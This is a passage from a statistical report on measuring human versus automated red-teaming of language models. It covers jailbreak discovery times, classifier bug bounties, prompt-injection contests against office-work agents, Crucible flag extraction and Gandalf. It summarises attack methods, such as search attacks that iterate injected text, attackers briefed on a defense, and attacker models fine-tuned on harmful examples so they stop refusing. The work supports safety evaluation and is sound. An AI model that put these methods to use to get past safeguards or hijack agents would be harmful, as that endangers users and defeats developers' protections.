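Suppose ten red-teamers have 30 minutes each. Four succeed, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, two leave after 12 minutes to take a call, and four run out of time. The average time to success among the four who succeed is 12.5 minutes. In the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the share who have not yet succeeded falls to 90%, 80%, 67% and then 53%. The median time to success is therefore over 30 minutes, and the success rate at the cutoff is about 47%. Counting the two who left early as failures would give 40%. The area under the curve up to the cutoff gives the average time until success or the end of the 30 minutes, about 22 minutes.

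The method assumes that people who stopped early would have done as well as those who kept going. That assumption fits someone who stopped to take a phone call, but not someone who gave up in frustration. The method also can't show what would have happened after the cutoff. A simpler option is to mark unfinished results as lower bounds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports how cheaply testers can find a jailbreak for each model, puts a greater-than sign where they found none.

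### Expert hours on the strongest safeguards

Time measurements are easier to interpret when the attackers continue until they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this with universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that its testers have found one for every system they examined. For requests about biological misuse, expert red-teamers needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

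Each figure seems to come from a single success, and the time to a single success varies widely. Even if the chance of success per minute were constant and identical for the two systems, one time would be at least 40 times the other in about one pair of tests in twenty. The experts' methods are better evidence, because they used a publicly known weakness on the first system but had to develop a new method for the second.

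Expert hours also vary widely by type of request. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It also reports that the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another system. Expert hours spent this way include a great deal of computing, so these figures can't simply be used as the human side of a comparison with algorithms.

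Anthropic has published both hours and queries for red-teaming of the classifiers that guard some of its models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to find universal jailbreaks that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

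| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours (average for four universal jailbreaks) |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours (average for high-risk vulnerabilities) |

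The last two systems are equally strong when measured by queries, but one looks three times as strong as the other when measured by hours. The hours are hard to compare because they are self-reported, and because 100 hours is the time for one attack that answered all eight questions, while 33 hours is an average over less complete attacks. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward scheme between the two tests. The query rates are uncertain too, since two discoveries in 226,000 queries are consistent with a true rate from about 0.001 to 0.03 per thousand queries.

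Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version of the system in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. If we treat this as a censored result and assume a constant chance of success per hour, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, an average discovery time below about 570 hours for similar red-teamers. This bound may not apply to other attackers. No participant in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

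### Effort that no query count records

The institute's experts spent 10 minutes on the weaker system, but that figure excludes the time someone else had spent discovering the publicly known weakness. Most budgets leave out this kind of preparation.

A count of human hours mainly omits the red-teamers' experience. Most of the red-teamers in the study by Li and colleagues had tested at least three leading language models before release. In their 30-minute attempts, they drew on that experience and on a catalog of jailbreak tactics that their employer, Scale AI, had built up over dozens of commercial projects. They found the biosecurity questions difficult to break in 30 minutes because they had no technical background in the subject, so the researchers lifted the limit.

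Automated attacks also use human labor. GPTFuzzer's $0.47 cost excludes the work that went into its 25 starting templates, even though Martignago and colleagues credit those templates for its strong performance. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared a random search for universal jailbreaks with an expert-guided one. On the two models where either search succeeded, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many.

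Someone may have to prepare the attacker model, because models with safety training often refuse to help with red teaming. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, overcame this in 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples.

Adapting an attack to a defense can take a lot of work without using more queries. Nasr and colleagues tested their search attack on MELON, which runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full information about how MELON worked. The query limit was the same in both cases, so a budget stated in queries would not show the difference.

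An accountant would spread such costs over every later use, as the worked example did with the engineer's ten hours, but it's unclear how many uses to count. The next defense may make a trained attacker model obsolete, though a red-teamer's experience may still help against it.

### The capability of the attacker model

Many automated attacks use a language model to write their prompts, and a stronger model usually writes better ones. Panfilov and colleagues measured this by pairing attacker models with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. They ran four attacks that imitate human persuasion on 50 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. For a given target, success depended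 on the gap between the two models' scores and fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker.

Using a different attacker model can change a study's result even when the algorithm and the number of queries stay the same. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign that covered 7,826 harmful requests and obtained 620 confirmed harmful responses from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from the newer Fable 5.1. The newer model looks about twice as vulnerable, but the researchers used a different attacker model against it, and one of their campaigns against Fable 5 ran only at partial scale. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

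Panfilov and colleagues also use their curve to forecast human red-teaming. They treat a person as an attacker with an exam score of 0.898, well above the 0.62 of their strongest attacker model, and predict that people will succeed less and less as targets improve. This forecast is weak because an exam score is a rough measure of skill at manipulating a model, and people's ability as attackers isn't fixed, since they can use newer models to help them. The early Llama models were also much more robust than their scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training.

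AISI's data point the same way as those exceptions. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks that people wrote in a public competition, and found that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. Its researchers conclude that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them. The two groups used different attacks and models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that human red-teamers will fall behind simply because targets become more capable.

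### Circuit Breakers in 2024 and 2025

Circuit Breakers is a defense that alters a model's internal processing to stop it from producing harmful output. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, at least one of six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of HarmBench requests to a model with this defense. In 2025, the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests against the same defense.

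The two studies used different judges and may have attacked different models. Li and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the summary of experiments by Nasr and colleagues lists the defense and the benchmark but no base model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o apply HarmBench's grading instructions and then had people review the successes. Nasr and colleagues scored each attempt by combining HarmBench's own classifier with a measure of how likely the model was to produce the forbidden text, and checked the successful attacks by hand. Because people checked successes in both studies, the judges are unlikely to explain the 92-point difference, though a different base model might explain some of it.

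The six earlier programs, including GCG and GPTFuzzer, ran at HarmBench's default settings. The 2025 attacker started as a model without safety training, was given the section of the Circuit Breakers paper that explains the method, and kept learning during the attack. It made 160 attempts per request, in 32 sessions of five, and used the score after each attempt to write the next. Nobody has varied these advantages one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

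This change affects how human red-teamers compare with automated attacks. Li and colleagues found that the humans beat the six combined attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defenses where they could run both. They call the combined rate an upper bound on automated success, but it is an upper bound only for those six programs at those settings. If the 100% success rate that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 holds for the same model, no human team could beat the program's rate on Circuit Breakers, though one could still use fewer resources. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure the resources an attack took, so their result doesn't show whether the program took more or less effort than a red-teamer's 30 minutes.

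## Many people against one run of an algorithm

An open contest has hundreds of human attackers, each with their own ideas, while researchers often run an algorithm only once. Nasr and colleagues did both in the comparison that opened this report. The contestants together broke all 29 scenarios, and a search algorithm broke 69% of them. When the researchers compared the algorithm with single contestants, most of the human lead disappeared.

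### The contest and the search attack

Over 500 people took part in the online contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. The challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work such as reading messages, managing a calendar and booking travel. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task that the agent should refuse, such as emailing a stranger. Contestants wrote text that the platform hid in something the agent would read. They watched the agent's reasoning and actions live, learned whether the attack had worked, and could try again. The organizers gave the models pseudonyms and didn't tell contestants that some models might have defenses.

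At every step, the search attack showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro some earlier attempts with their results and asked for eight new attempts. Another model then scored each result from 1 to 10. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, and the researchers ran it once.

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, and the human success rate of 100% on these is pooled across contestants. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two.

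### How pooling raises a success rate

Suppose 100 people attack a scenario, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the group has a 99.4% chance that at least one person succeeds. This is the best-of-K formula with people in place of attempts. The table gives the group's chance for other cases.

| Chance that one person succeeds | 10 people | 100 people | 400 people |
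|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Someone with a 5% chance of breaking each of the 29 scenarios would break one or two on average. A hundred such people would have about an 84% chance of breaking all 29 between them. A pooled rate of 100% is therefore possible even if every person in the group is a weak attacker.

Differences in skill raise the pooled rate further. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of success, the group succeeds 63% of the time. If one of them is an expert who always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average chance is still 1%, but the group succeeds every time. Skill does tend to be uneven in contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concludes that a few skilled participants probably had a disproportionate influence on the results of its competition.

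Pooling also hides how hard a target was. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analyzed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. About 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the final one, but the pooled rate for both is 100%. The individual rate also depends on who counts as a participant. If all 504 people who registered are counted, the rate for the final challenge falls to about 15%.

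A developer who wants to know whether anyone can break a system may still prefer the pooled figure. NIST, the US standards agency, summarized the 2026 competition in terms of "at least one successful" attack. That wording is accurate, but it does not show how often attempts succeeded.

Sometimes the best individuals do as well as the whole crowd. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the 2026 competition, also ran one with AISI in which participants broke every model many times on every target behavior. At least three of the leading contestants had exactly 924 successes each. The tie suggests they had reached the maximum, in which case pooling everyone's results would have added nothing to theirs.

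### One person against one run

On 29 scenarios, the search attack's 69% success rate means 20 successes, and the best contestant's 75% is closest to 22. The contestant's lead was therefore about two scenarios. Nasr and colleagues say that the search attack's results vary widely between runs, so a second run could have erased or doubled this lead.

Choosing the best of three people also favors the humans. Suppose the three contestants and the algorithm were equally good, each with a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario. Their totals would still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 scenarios, and the best of the three people would break about 22 on average, as many as the best contestant actually broke. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so luck probably matters somewhat less than this calculation implies. Still, a lead of two scenarios is weak evidence that the best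 contestant was a better attacker than the algorithm, and the other two contestants did worse than the algorithm. People who attempt every scenario are also unlikely to be typical contestants.

Another weakness of the individual scores is that contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the algorithm followed the same procedure on each. A person who gave up after three tries gets the same zero as someone who failed after 300. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each of the 29 scenarios. A quota would show which failures came from too few tries, although it couldn't make people try equally hard.

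### Restarting the algorithm

Running an algorithm again from scratch is the nearest equivalent to adding another person. Nasr and colleagues make two predictions about their search attack that they didn't test. They expect several independent runs to improve it significantly, and they believe parallel runs would achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, which resisted the attack better than the other models they tested.

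How much restarts help depends on why the first run failed. If each run had a 69% chance on every scenario, two runs would together break 90% of the scenarios and three runs 97%. If the search attack always broke the same 20 scenarios and never the other nine, any number of runs would still break 69%. The actual benefit is presumably somewhere in between, but the researchers don't identify the nine failures or report repeated runs on them.

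An experiment on a different task gives some idea of how much repeated runs can add. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. One run reproduced 56 and a second run with the same setup reproduced 52, but together they reproduced only 63 different vulnerabilities. If every vulnerability had been equally difficult, the two runs together should have reproduced about 79. A third run on the remaining 37 added one more, and further runs added none.

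In that experiment, the second run solved 7 (16%) of the 44 cases that the first missed. If a second run of the search attack broke the same share of the nine scenarios that its first run missed, it would break one or two more. The algorithm would then be about level with the best contestant and still seven or eight scenarios behind the crowd. This is only an illustration, since the search attack may vary more between runs than the kernel agents did.

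Restarts need not increase the query budget. The search attack rarely improved after 200 queries, so splitting the 800-query limit into four runs of 200 might well work better than a single long run.

Extra runs of one algorithm don't bring the variety that extra people do. Every run of the search attack uses the same model, with the same fixed instructions, to suggest changes, so the runs probably fail in similar ways. The attack tried encoded text, several languages and messages disguised as system logs, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attempts. A mixed group of algorithms would resemble a crowd more closely. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues pooled six programs, while its human team had at most three people per request.

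Researchers who already have contest records can measure the effect of crowd size directly, with the formula that gives a best-of-N rate from a batch of stored attempts. If n people attempted a scenario and b of them broke it, the chance that a random group of m contestants includes at least one of the successful ones is:

- group success rate = 1 − C(n − b, m)/C(n, m)

Suppose 300 people attempted a scenario and six succeeded. A contestant chosen at random has a 2% chance of being one of the six. A group of 10 has a 19% chance of including one of them, a group of 50 has a 67% chance, and all 300 are certain to. The calculation assumes that contestants don't share their attacks.

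Averaging this rate over the 29 scenarios would give a human success rate for any group size, which researchers could compare with the success rate of the same number of algorithm runs. Nasr and colleagues report the human rate for their largest group and the algorithm's rate for one run.

### Differences in goals and scoring

The contest rewarded people for short attacks, a pressure that did not apply to the search attack. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. Whoever had the shortest successful text on a challenge won $200, and rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers also shared $14,600. The organizers wanted contestants to keep improving their attacks, but contestants who spent time shortening attacks that already worked had less time for scenarios that nobody had broken. This probably lowered individual scores more than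 the pooled rate, which counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded.

Contestants also had a harder goal. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, while the search attack needed only the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues dropped the extra condition when they reported human successes in the main paper so that both sides were scored by the same rule, but the contestants had worked under the stricter one. A contestant who hijacked the agent but ruined the user's task saw a failure message, and may have abandoned an approach that would have counted in the published comparison. The 75% may therefore understate what the best individual could have done under the algorithm's rule.

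Appeals, by contrast, could only raise the human score. The automatic check sometimes made mistakes, so contestants could ask a human judge to review a submission, and they had reason to appeal only their failures. The researchers describe no similar review of the search attack's failures.

### Success rates per submission

Nasr and colleagues also report the share of contest submissions that succeeded, for five defenses with six model versions each. In 23 of these 30 combinations, the rate was below 10%, and in several below 1%. The table shows some of their results. PromptGuard and Protect AI are filters that look for injected instructions, Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, and MELON runs the model a second time to check its actions. "Low" refers to a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it acts.

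| Defense | Model | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | GPT-5 Mini (low) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5 (low) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |

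The low rates don't contradict the pooled rate of 100%, because one success in several hundred submissions is enough to break a scenario. The 0.0% rates in three defended cases are harder to reconcile with it, since the researchers say that contestants defeated every challenge. Rounding could explain a zero only if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded. Alternatively, the per-submission rates may have kept the condition about the user's task, so that an attack could count toward the pooled rate but not toward these.

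The researchers don't say how many submissions each case received. They counted 69 successful attacks against MELON, and the average success rate across the six model versions was about 1%, which implies roughly 6,600 submissions, or 1,100 per model version. The same calculation gives about 600 per version for repeating the user's request and 260 for Spotlighting. These estimates assume that contestants divided their submissions evenly among the models and that success was defined the same way for the counts and the rates. Either assumption could be wrong.

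If the estimates are about right, the whole crowd sent about as many queries per scenario as the search attack could, but spread them over many people. The crowd's advantage would then have come more from its variety of starting points than from its number of queries, which fits the researchers' expectation that several runs would beat one. The estimates also change how to read the researchers' statement that people were collectively more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. That figure leaves out the queries of everyone who tried the same scenario and failed.

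### Higher rates against defended models

The success rate was higher with the defense than without it in 17 of the 30 cases, equal in three, and lower in ten, five of which involved MELON. Taken at face value, these results would mean that most of the defenses made the models easier to attack.

For PromptGuard, that is very unlikely. A filter blocks texts that look like attacks, which can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. If contestants had sent the same texts to both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate could not have risen from 9.3% to 23.8% except by luck. The two versions must have received different texts, or the same texts in different proportions. The same applies to Protect AI and MELON. Together, the three defenses account for 10 of the 17 increases. Repeating the user's request and spotlighting both change what the model reads, so they could in principle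 make it easier to mislead.

The search attack's results also suggest that the difference came from the submissions. The attack ran on each scenario once with each defense and once without it, and no defense raised its success rate by more than three percentage points.

Nasr and colleagues don't explain the human figures, so the explanations that follow are conjecture. One is that people reused their attacks. The user's task and the attacker's task were the same in both versions of a challenge, so a contestant who had solved one version could paste the winning text into the other. If most people tried the undefended version first, their failed drafts would lower its success rate, and their finished attacks would raise the rate for the defended version.

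The 2026 competition's organizers found that successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. This is some evidence against the idea that people improved as they went, since improvement should have raised the rate. But the overall rate could also have stayed steady if experienced contestants got better while beginners kept joining.

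The two versions may also have attracted different people. Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions in an open contest may come from inexperienced attackers or from people who repeatedly send the same thing, possibly with a script. A few hundred such submissions to the undefended model would make it look safer than it is. In the 2026 competition, the organizers found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it, and concluded that the differences came from the models. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to reveal much, and counting attackers doesn't show how skilled they were.

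The prize for short attacks could have had a similar effect. Someone with an attack that worked might submit dozens of shorter versions, many of which would also work. A challenge where several people competed for the $200 could therefore have a high success rate even if few people had broken it. For GPT-5 Mini, where most of the rates were below 1%, the difference between the two versions may be due to a handful of successes.

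Sending the same texts to both versions would rule out most of these explanations. *Render Before Reading* did something similar when it tested whether showing a model untrusted text as an image protects it. The researchers pooled the attacks found by three methods, one of them human red-teaming, and replayed them all against each of six models, as text and as images. The pooled rate covers 45 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, but the human red-teamers worked on only 42 of them, so they could have contributed successes on at most 93% of the pairs.

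An attack written against one version of a model isn't tuned to the other. If contestants had developed all their attacks on the undefended model, replaying them on the defended one would measure how well the defense blocks existing attacks, but a person who could work directly against the defense might do better.

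## Who volunteers and who chooses to automate

In most studies of human red-teaming, people choose whether to take part, how long to keep trying and whether to write a program to help them, instead of being assigned at random as in a drug trial. This self-selection becomes a confound when people who make different choices also differ in skill, free time or determination.

Self-selection can happen at three points. Most people don't enter a contest, some entrants leave after failing, and a few write a script while the rest type by hand. The Crucible study, which found that automation far outperformed manual work, let its participants make all three choices.

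### The Crucible study

Dreadnode, a company that makes red-teaming software, runs Crucible. In most of the 30 language-model challenges that Mulla and colleagues analyzed, a player has to extract a secret string called a flag, which may be in a chatbot's instructions or in a database the model can read. The targets were mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. The success rates count each user once per challenge, so they are based on 6,627 user-challenge pairs. The paper gives percentages for each group, from which the number of solved pairs can be calculated.

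| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |

The headline comparison is between the last row and the first. Counting the mixed pairs as automated lowered the automated rate. If they had been counted as manual, the automated rate would have been 76.9% and the manual rate 48.1%. The manual rate barely changes because there are so many manual pairs, while the automated rate is based on 347.

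Those 347 pairs may come from very few people. Mulla and colleagues say 5.2% of users used automation, but 5.2% is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627). Elsewhere they give 3–5% of users, which would be 50 to 84 people, each automating four to seven challenges on average. A few strong players could therefore have raised the success rate for automation considerably.

### Labels that depend on persistence

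The researchers inferred from the logs whether players had automated their sessions, because nobody had asked them. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and put the rest through further stages of classification. Automated sessions tended to have regular gaps between messages, while people paused to read and think. The researchers acknowledge that the process probably labels some manual sessions as automated, especially when a person worked at a steady pace.

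A label based partly on the number of requests also separates patient players from impatient ones. Suppose nobody uses a script and every message has a 5% chance of success. Half the players quit after eight failures, and the other half are willing to send 500 messages. If sessions of ten messages or fewer count as manual and all others as automated, the "manual" success rate is 53% and the "automated" one is almost 100%.

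The bias could also go the other way if nobody quit early, since every short session would then be a quick success and manual work would look perfect. But quitting early must have been common on Crucible, because more than half of the manual pairs ended without a solution and manual work averaged only 8.0 attempts, against 472.5 for automated work. Mulla and colleagues argue that the consistent difference in performance supports their labels, but labels that merely sorted players by patience would also produce a consistent difference.

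The study reports the two averages as attempts per session, but they add up to its total only if they are averages per pair (347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200). If so, the pairs that used automation made about 164,000 of the attempts and solved one challenge per 680 attempts, while the manual pairs solved one per 17. Automation therefore ranks ahead per challenge but behind per attempt. Players solved many easy challenges by hand in a few messages, so this gap doesn't show that a person's message was forty times as good as a program's.

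Whether persistence is a confound here depends on the question. In one of the paper's examples, an automated session got a flag out of a database assistant on its 614th message. The researchers think a person would have abandoned that approach after dozens of failures, which is probably right, and scripts have a real advantage in that the next attempt takes almost no effort. The extra persistence is part of the answer if the question is whether giving someone a script helps them break a system, but it has to be the same on both sides if the question is whether programs write better attacks than people do.

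The effect of skill is harder to separate from the effect of automation, because the study didn't measure skill. People who can write a script for an unfamiliar interface probably know more about security and language models than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand too.

### Reweighting by challenge

The players who automated also chose which challenges to attempt. If they favored easy ones, their success rate would be higher for that reason alone. The paper's table of results by challenge makes it possible to check, by asking how well manual players would have done if they had spread themselves over the challenges as the automators did:

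- reweighted manual rate = sum over challenges of (aᵢ ÷ 347) × mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the number of automated pairs on a challenge and mᵢ is the manual success rate on it. The table gives only rounded percentages, but whole-number counts consistent with them add up to exactly 347 automated pairs and 241 automated solves. A few of these counts could be off by one or two, which would hardly change the result. The seven challenges listed below account for about half of the automated pairs.

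| Challenge | Manual success rate | Automated pairs | Solves expected at the manual rate | Actual automated solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | 84% | 41 | 34.6 | 39 |
| puppeteer3 | 52% | 32 | 16.7 | 23 |
| puppeteer4 | 60% | 26 | 15.6 | 20 |
| popcorn | 0% | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| whatistheflag | 71% | 21 | 15.0 | 21 |
| puppeteer1 | 81% | 20 | 16.2 | 19 |
| extractor | 33% | 15 | 5.0 | 4 |
| The other 23 | 38% (reweighted) | 170 | 65.1 | 104 |
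| All 30 | 48.5% (reweighted) | 347 | 168.4 | 241 |

The manual rate rises from 47.6% to 48.5%, so the mix of challenges explains about one point of the 22-point gap.

That small change is the net result of two larger, opposing ones. No manual player succeeded on two challenges, popcorn and deeptweak, which account for 38 of the automated pairs. Without these two, the reweighted manual rate is 54.5% and the automated rate 71.5%, a gap of 17 points. So on the other 28 challenges, automators did favor ones that were easier by hand. Popcorn's manual rate of zero rests on only four pairs. The remaining gap is 17 to 21 points, depending on how one treats the two challenges. It could reflect persistence, skill and any real advantage of automated attacks, but the data can't separate their effects.

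Mulla and colleagues caution that people who solve a challenge by hand in five minutes have no reason to write a script, so automation tends to appear on harder challenges, which may exaggerate its advantage there. Their table only partly supports this. Popcorn and deeptweak, where automation was most common, were hard. But players used automation on only about 1% of pairs for two other hard challenges, fragile and extractor2, and on 8% for bear4, which 85% of players solved. The caveat probably applies better within a single challenge, where quick solvers raise the manual success rate and people who write a script have already decided to keep trying, which raises the automated rate.

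Several details in the paper conflict:

- The text says that manual solutions to popcorn took 167 minutes, but the table shows no manual solves. Manual sessions by players who also automated might explain this.
- The text gives median solve times of 11.6 minutes for automated work and 1.5 minutes for manual work, and calls this a 5.2-fold difference. It is nearly eightfold.
- On whatistheflag4, the text has manual players finishing 6.7 times faster, while the table gives them an average of 321 hours against 0.6 for automation. A few people who came back weeks later could produce such an average, though it shows how little these times reveal about effort.

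The success rates are more reliable, since the counts behind them are consistent with one another. A year later, Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cited the same two percentages to support the company's new automated tool, but left out the caveats about selection.

Researchers could remove most of the problem by randomly assigning half of the volunteers to write scripts and half to work by hand. They would have to count each person's results in the assigned group, even if someone assigned to write scripts switched to working by hand, because regrouping people by the method they actually used would bring self-selection back. With the existing logs, the nearest substitute is to compare the share of challenges solved by the tenth attempt, the hundredth and so on, which would account for differences in persistence but not in skill.

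### Professionals, contestants and players

The kinds of people a study includes as human red-teamers, and the kinds it leaves out, depend on how it recruits. Feffer and colleagues sort participants in manual red-teaming into expert red-teamers, experts in other fields, crowdworkers and the general public.

Paid professionals, like those in the study by Li and colleagues, are less free to quit when a target resists, so dropout matters less. But they may not have much experience. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers and academic researchers. More than half had worked in red teaming for under a year. The interviewers found them through social networks and referrals, so the share may be different in the profession as a whole, but an employer's choice of staff clearly can't replace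 a measure of skill.

Public exercises go to the opposite extreme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enroll in the online qualifying round, and 457 people did. The paper says the organizers kept the criteria loose to attract people from many backgrounds. Results from such a group are better evidence of what ordinary users might stumble on than of what a determined attacker could do. Even an exercise open to everyone draws only people who hear about it and have time to spare. Crucible's users were similarly uneven. According to the logs, 598 were in Singapore and 559 in the United States, and Mulla and colleagues say that particular events and outreach affected where users came from.

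Success in open contests depends heavily on what entrants already know. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in one contest, 85% of participants who reported no expertise in either AI or such contests solved at most one challenge. Among those who reported knowing AI well but having little contest expertise, 91% solved several. Not all the tasks were attacks on language models, but the result is directly relevant to Crucible. People who know AI tools well are also the most likely to use them, so comparing a tool's users with non-users partly compares their expertise.

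Dropout can change a contest's success rate severalfold, as the table shows for the final challenge of the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analyzed. Seventy-four teams solved that challenge.

| Teams counted | Number | Share that solved the final challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All registered | 504 | 14.7% |
| Solved at least one challenge | 217 | 34.1% |
| Started the final challenge | 170 | 43.5% |
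| Solved ten or more challenges | 124 | 58.9% |

Bozdemir and colleagues' count of 217 "active" teams excludes teams that tried but solved nothing. The success rate on the introductory challenge among all teams that tried must therefore lie between 42.3%, the rate for registered teams, and 98%, the rate for active teams.

A program normally attacks every scenario for as long as its budget allows, so it has no equivalent to these dropouts. Comparing it with the 124 strongest teams would include only people who had already performed well, while comparing it with all 504 would count people who never typed a message as failed attackers.

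### Gandalf and players who pass earlier levels

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized version of the game for five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. A session is one player on one level, and it ends when the player enters the correct password or stops playing. Sessions averaged 7.7 prompts, close to the 8.0 for manual work on Crucible. In both cases, targets usually went unsolved because someone lost interest after a few tries.

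The game has six levels. The first has no defense, the second has a weak one, the next three have different defenses and appear in random order, and the last combines those three. Players must solve each level to see the next, so everyone who reached the last level had already beaten every earlier defense. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat the last level, depending on the type of application. An average visitor would presumably have done worse.

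Filtering of this kind can make a defense look weaker than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people start a game, 100 of them skilled. On a certain level, skilled players succeed 50% of the time and the rest 5%, for an overall rate of 9.5%. If players must first pass an easier level, and 90% of the skilled players and 20% of the others do, then 90 skilled players and 180 others remain, and their success rate on the original level is 20%. A program tested directly on that level would be compared with a human success rate about twice that of the full group.

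Pfister and colleagues address part of this by randomly assigning each player one of three models and one of three types of application. Players can't choose an easy target, and the random order of the middle levels makes those defenses comparable. However, they note that players must first pass the weakly defended level, which was slightly harder with GPT-4o-mini than with the other two models. Players who passed it with GPT-4o-mini may therefore have been more skilled, so the researchers compare how much protection each defense adds to the weak one rather than raw success rates.

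The 2026 prompt injection competition used a simpler safeguard. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the organizers gave the models random pseudonyms that differed between participants, and that the default model was also effectively random. This stopped participants from choosing a target by reputation, but they could still switch as soon as a model proved hard to break.

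Randomly assigning targets to participants shows how defenses compare against those participants. It doesn't make them similar to the people compared with automated attacks in other studies, and it doesn't prevent them from dropping out.

### Jailbreaks that people post online

Some human attacks come from forums and social media, where people share jailbreaks that worked on commercial chatbots. *A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal*, the paper that introduced HarmBench, cites research on such jailbreaks and suggests that it can serve as a baseline for automated methods. A collection of these jailbreaks takes little effort to test, but it is subject to survivorship bias. It contains almost no failures because few people post prompts that didn't work.

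Suppose people try 10,000 different prompts once each. A hundred of them have a 50% chance of working and the other 9,900 have a 1% chance. On average, 50 of the good prompts and 99 of the poor ones succeed, and their authors post them. Every posted prompt has worked once, but about two-thirds of them have only a 1% chance of working again. If researchers rerun the 149 prompts, about 17% of the attempts will succeed, compared with 1.5% of the original attempts.

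None of these numbers is a fair rate for "humans" in a comparison with an algorithm. The collection's perfect record is meaningless, the 1.5% can't be known from the posts, and the 17% applies to old prompts sent unchanged to a target. The 17% also falls as the prompts age, because developers can read the same forums and train their models against what they find. A collection from last year may do badly on this year's model even if the people who wrote it would quickly find something new. An algorithm that can query the current model then has an advantage because the human prompts are old.

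### Algorithms that reach publication

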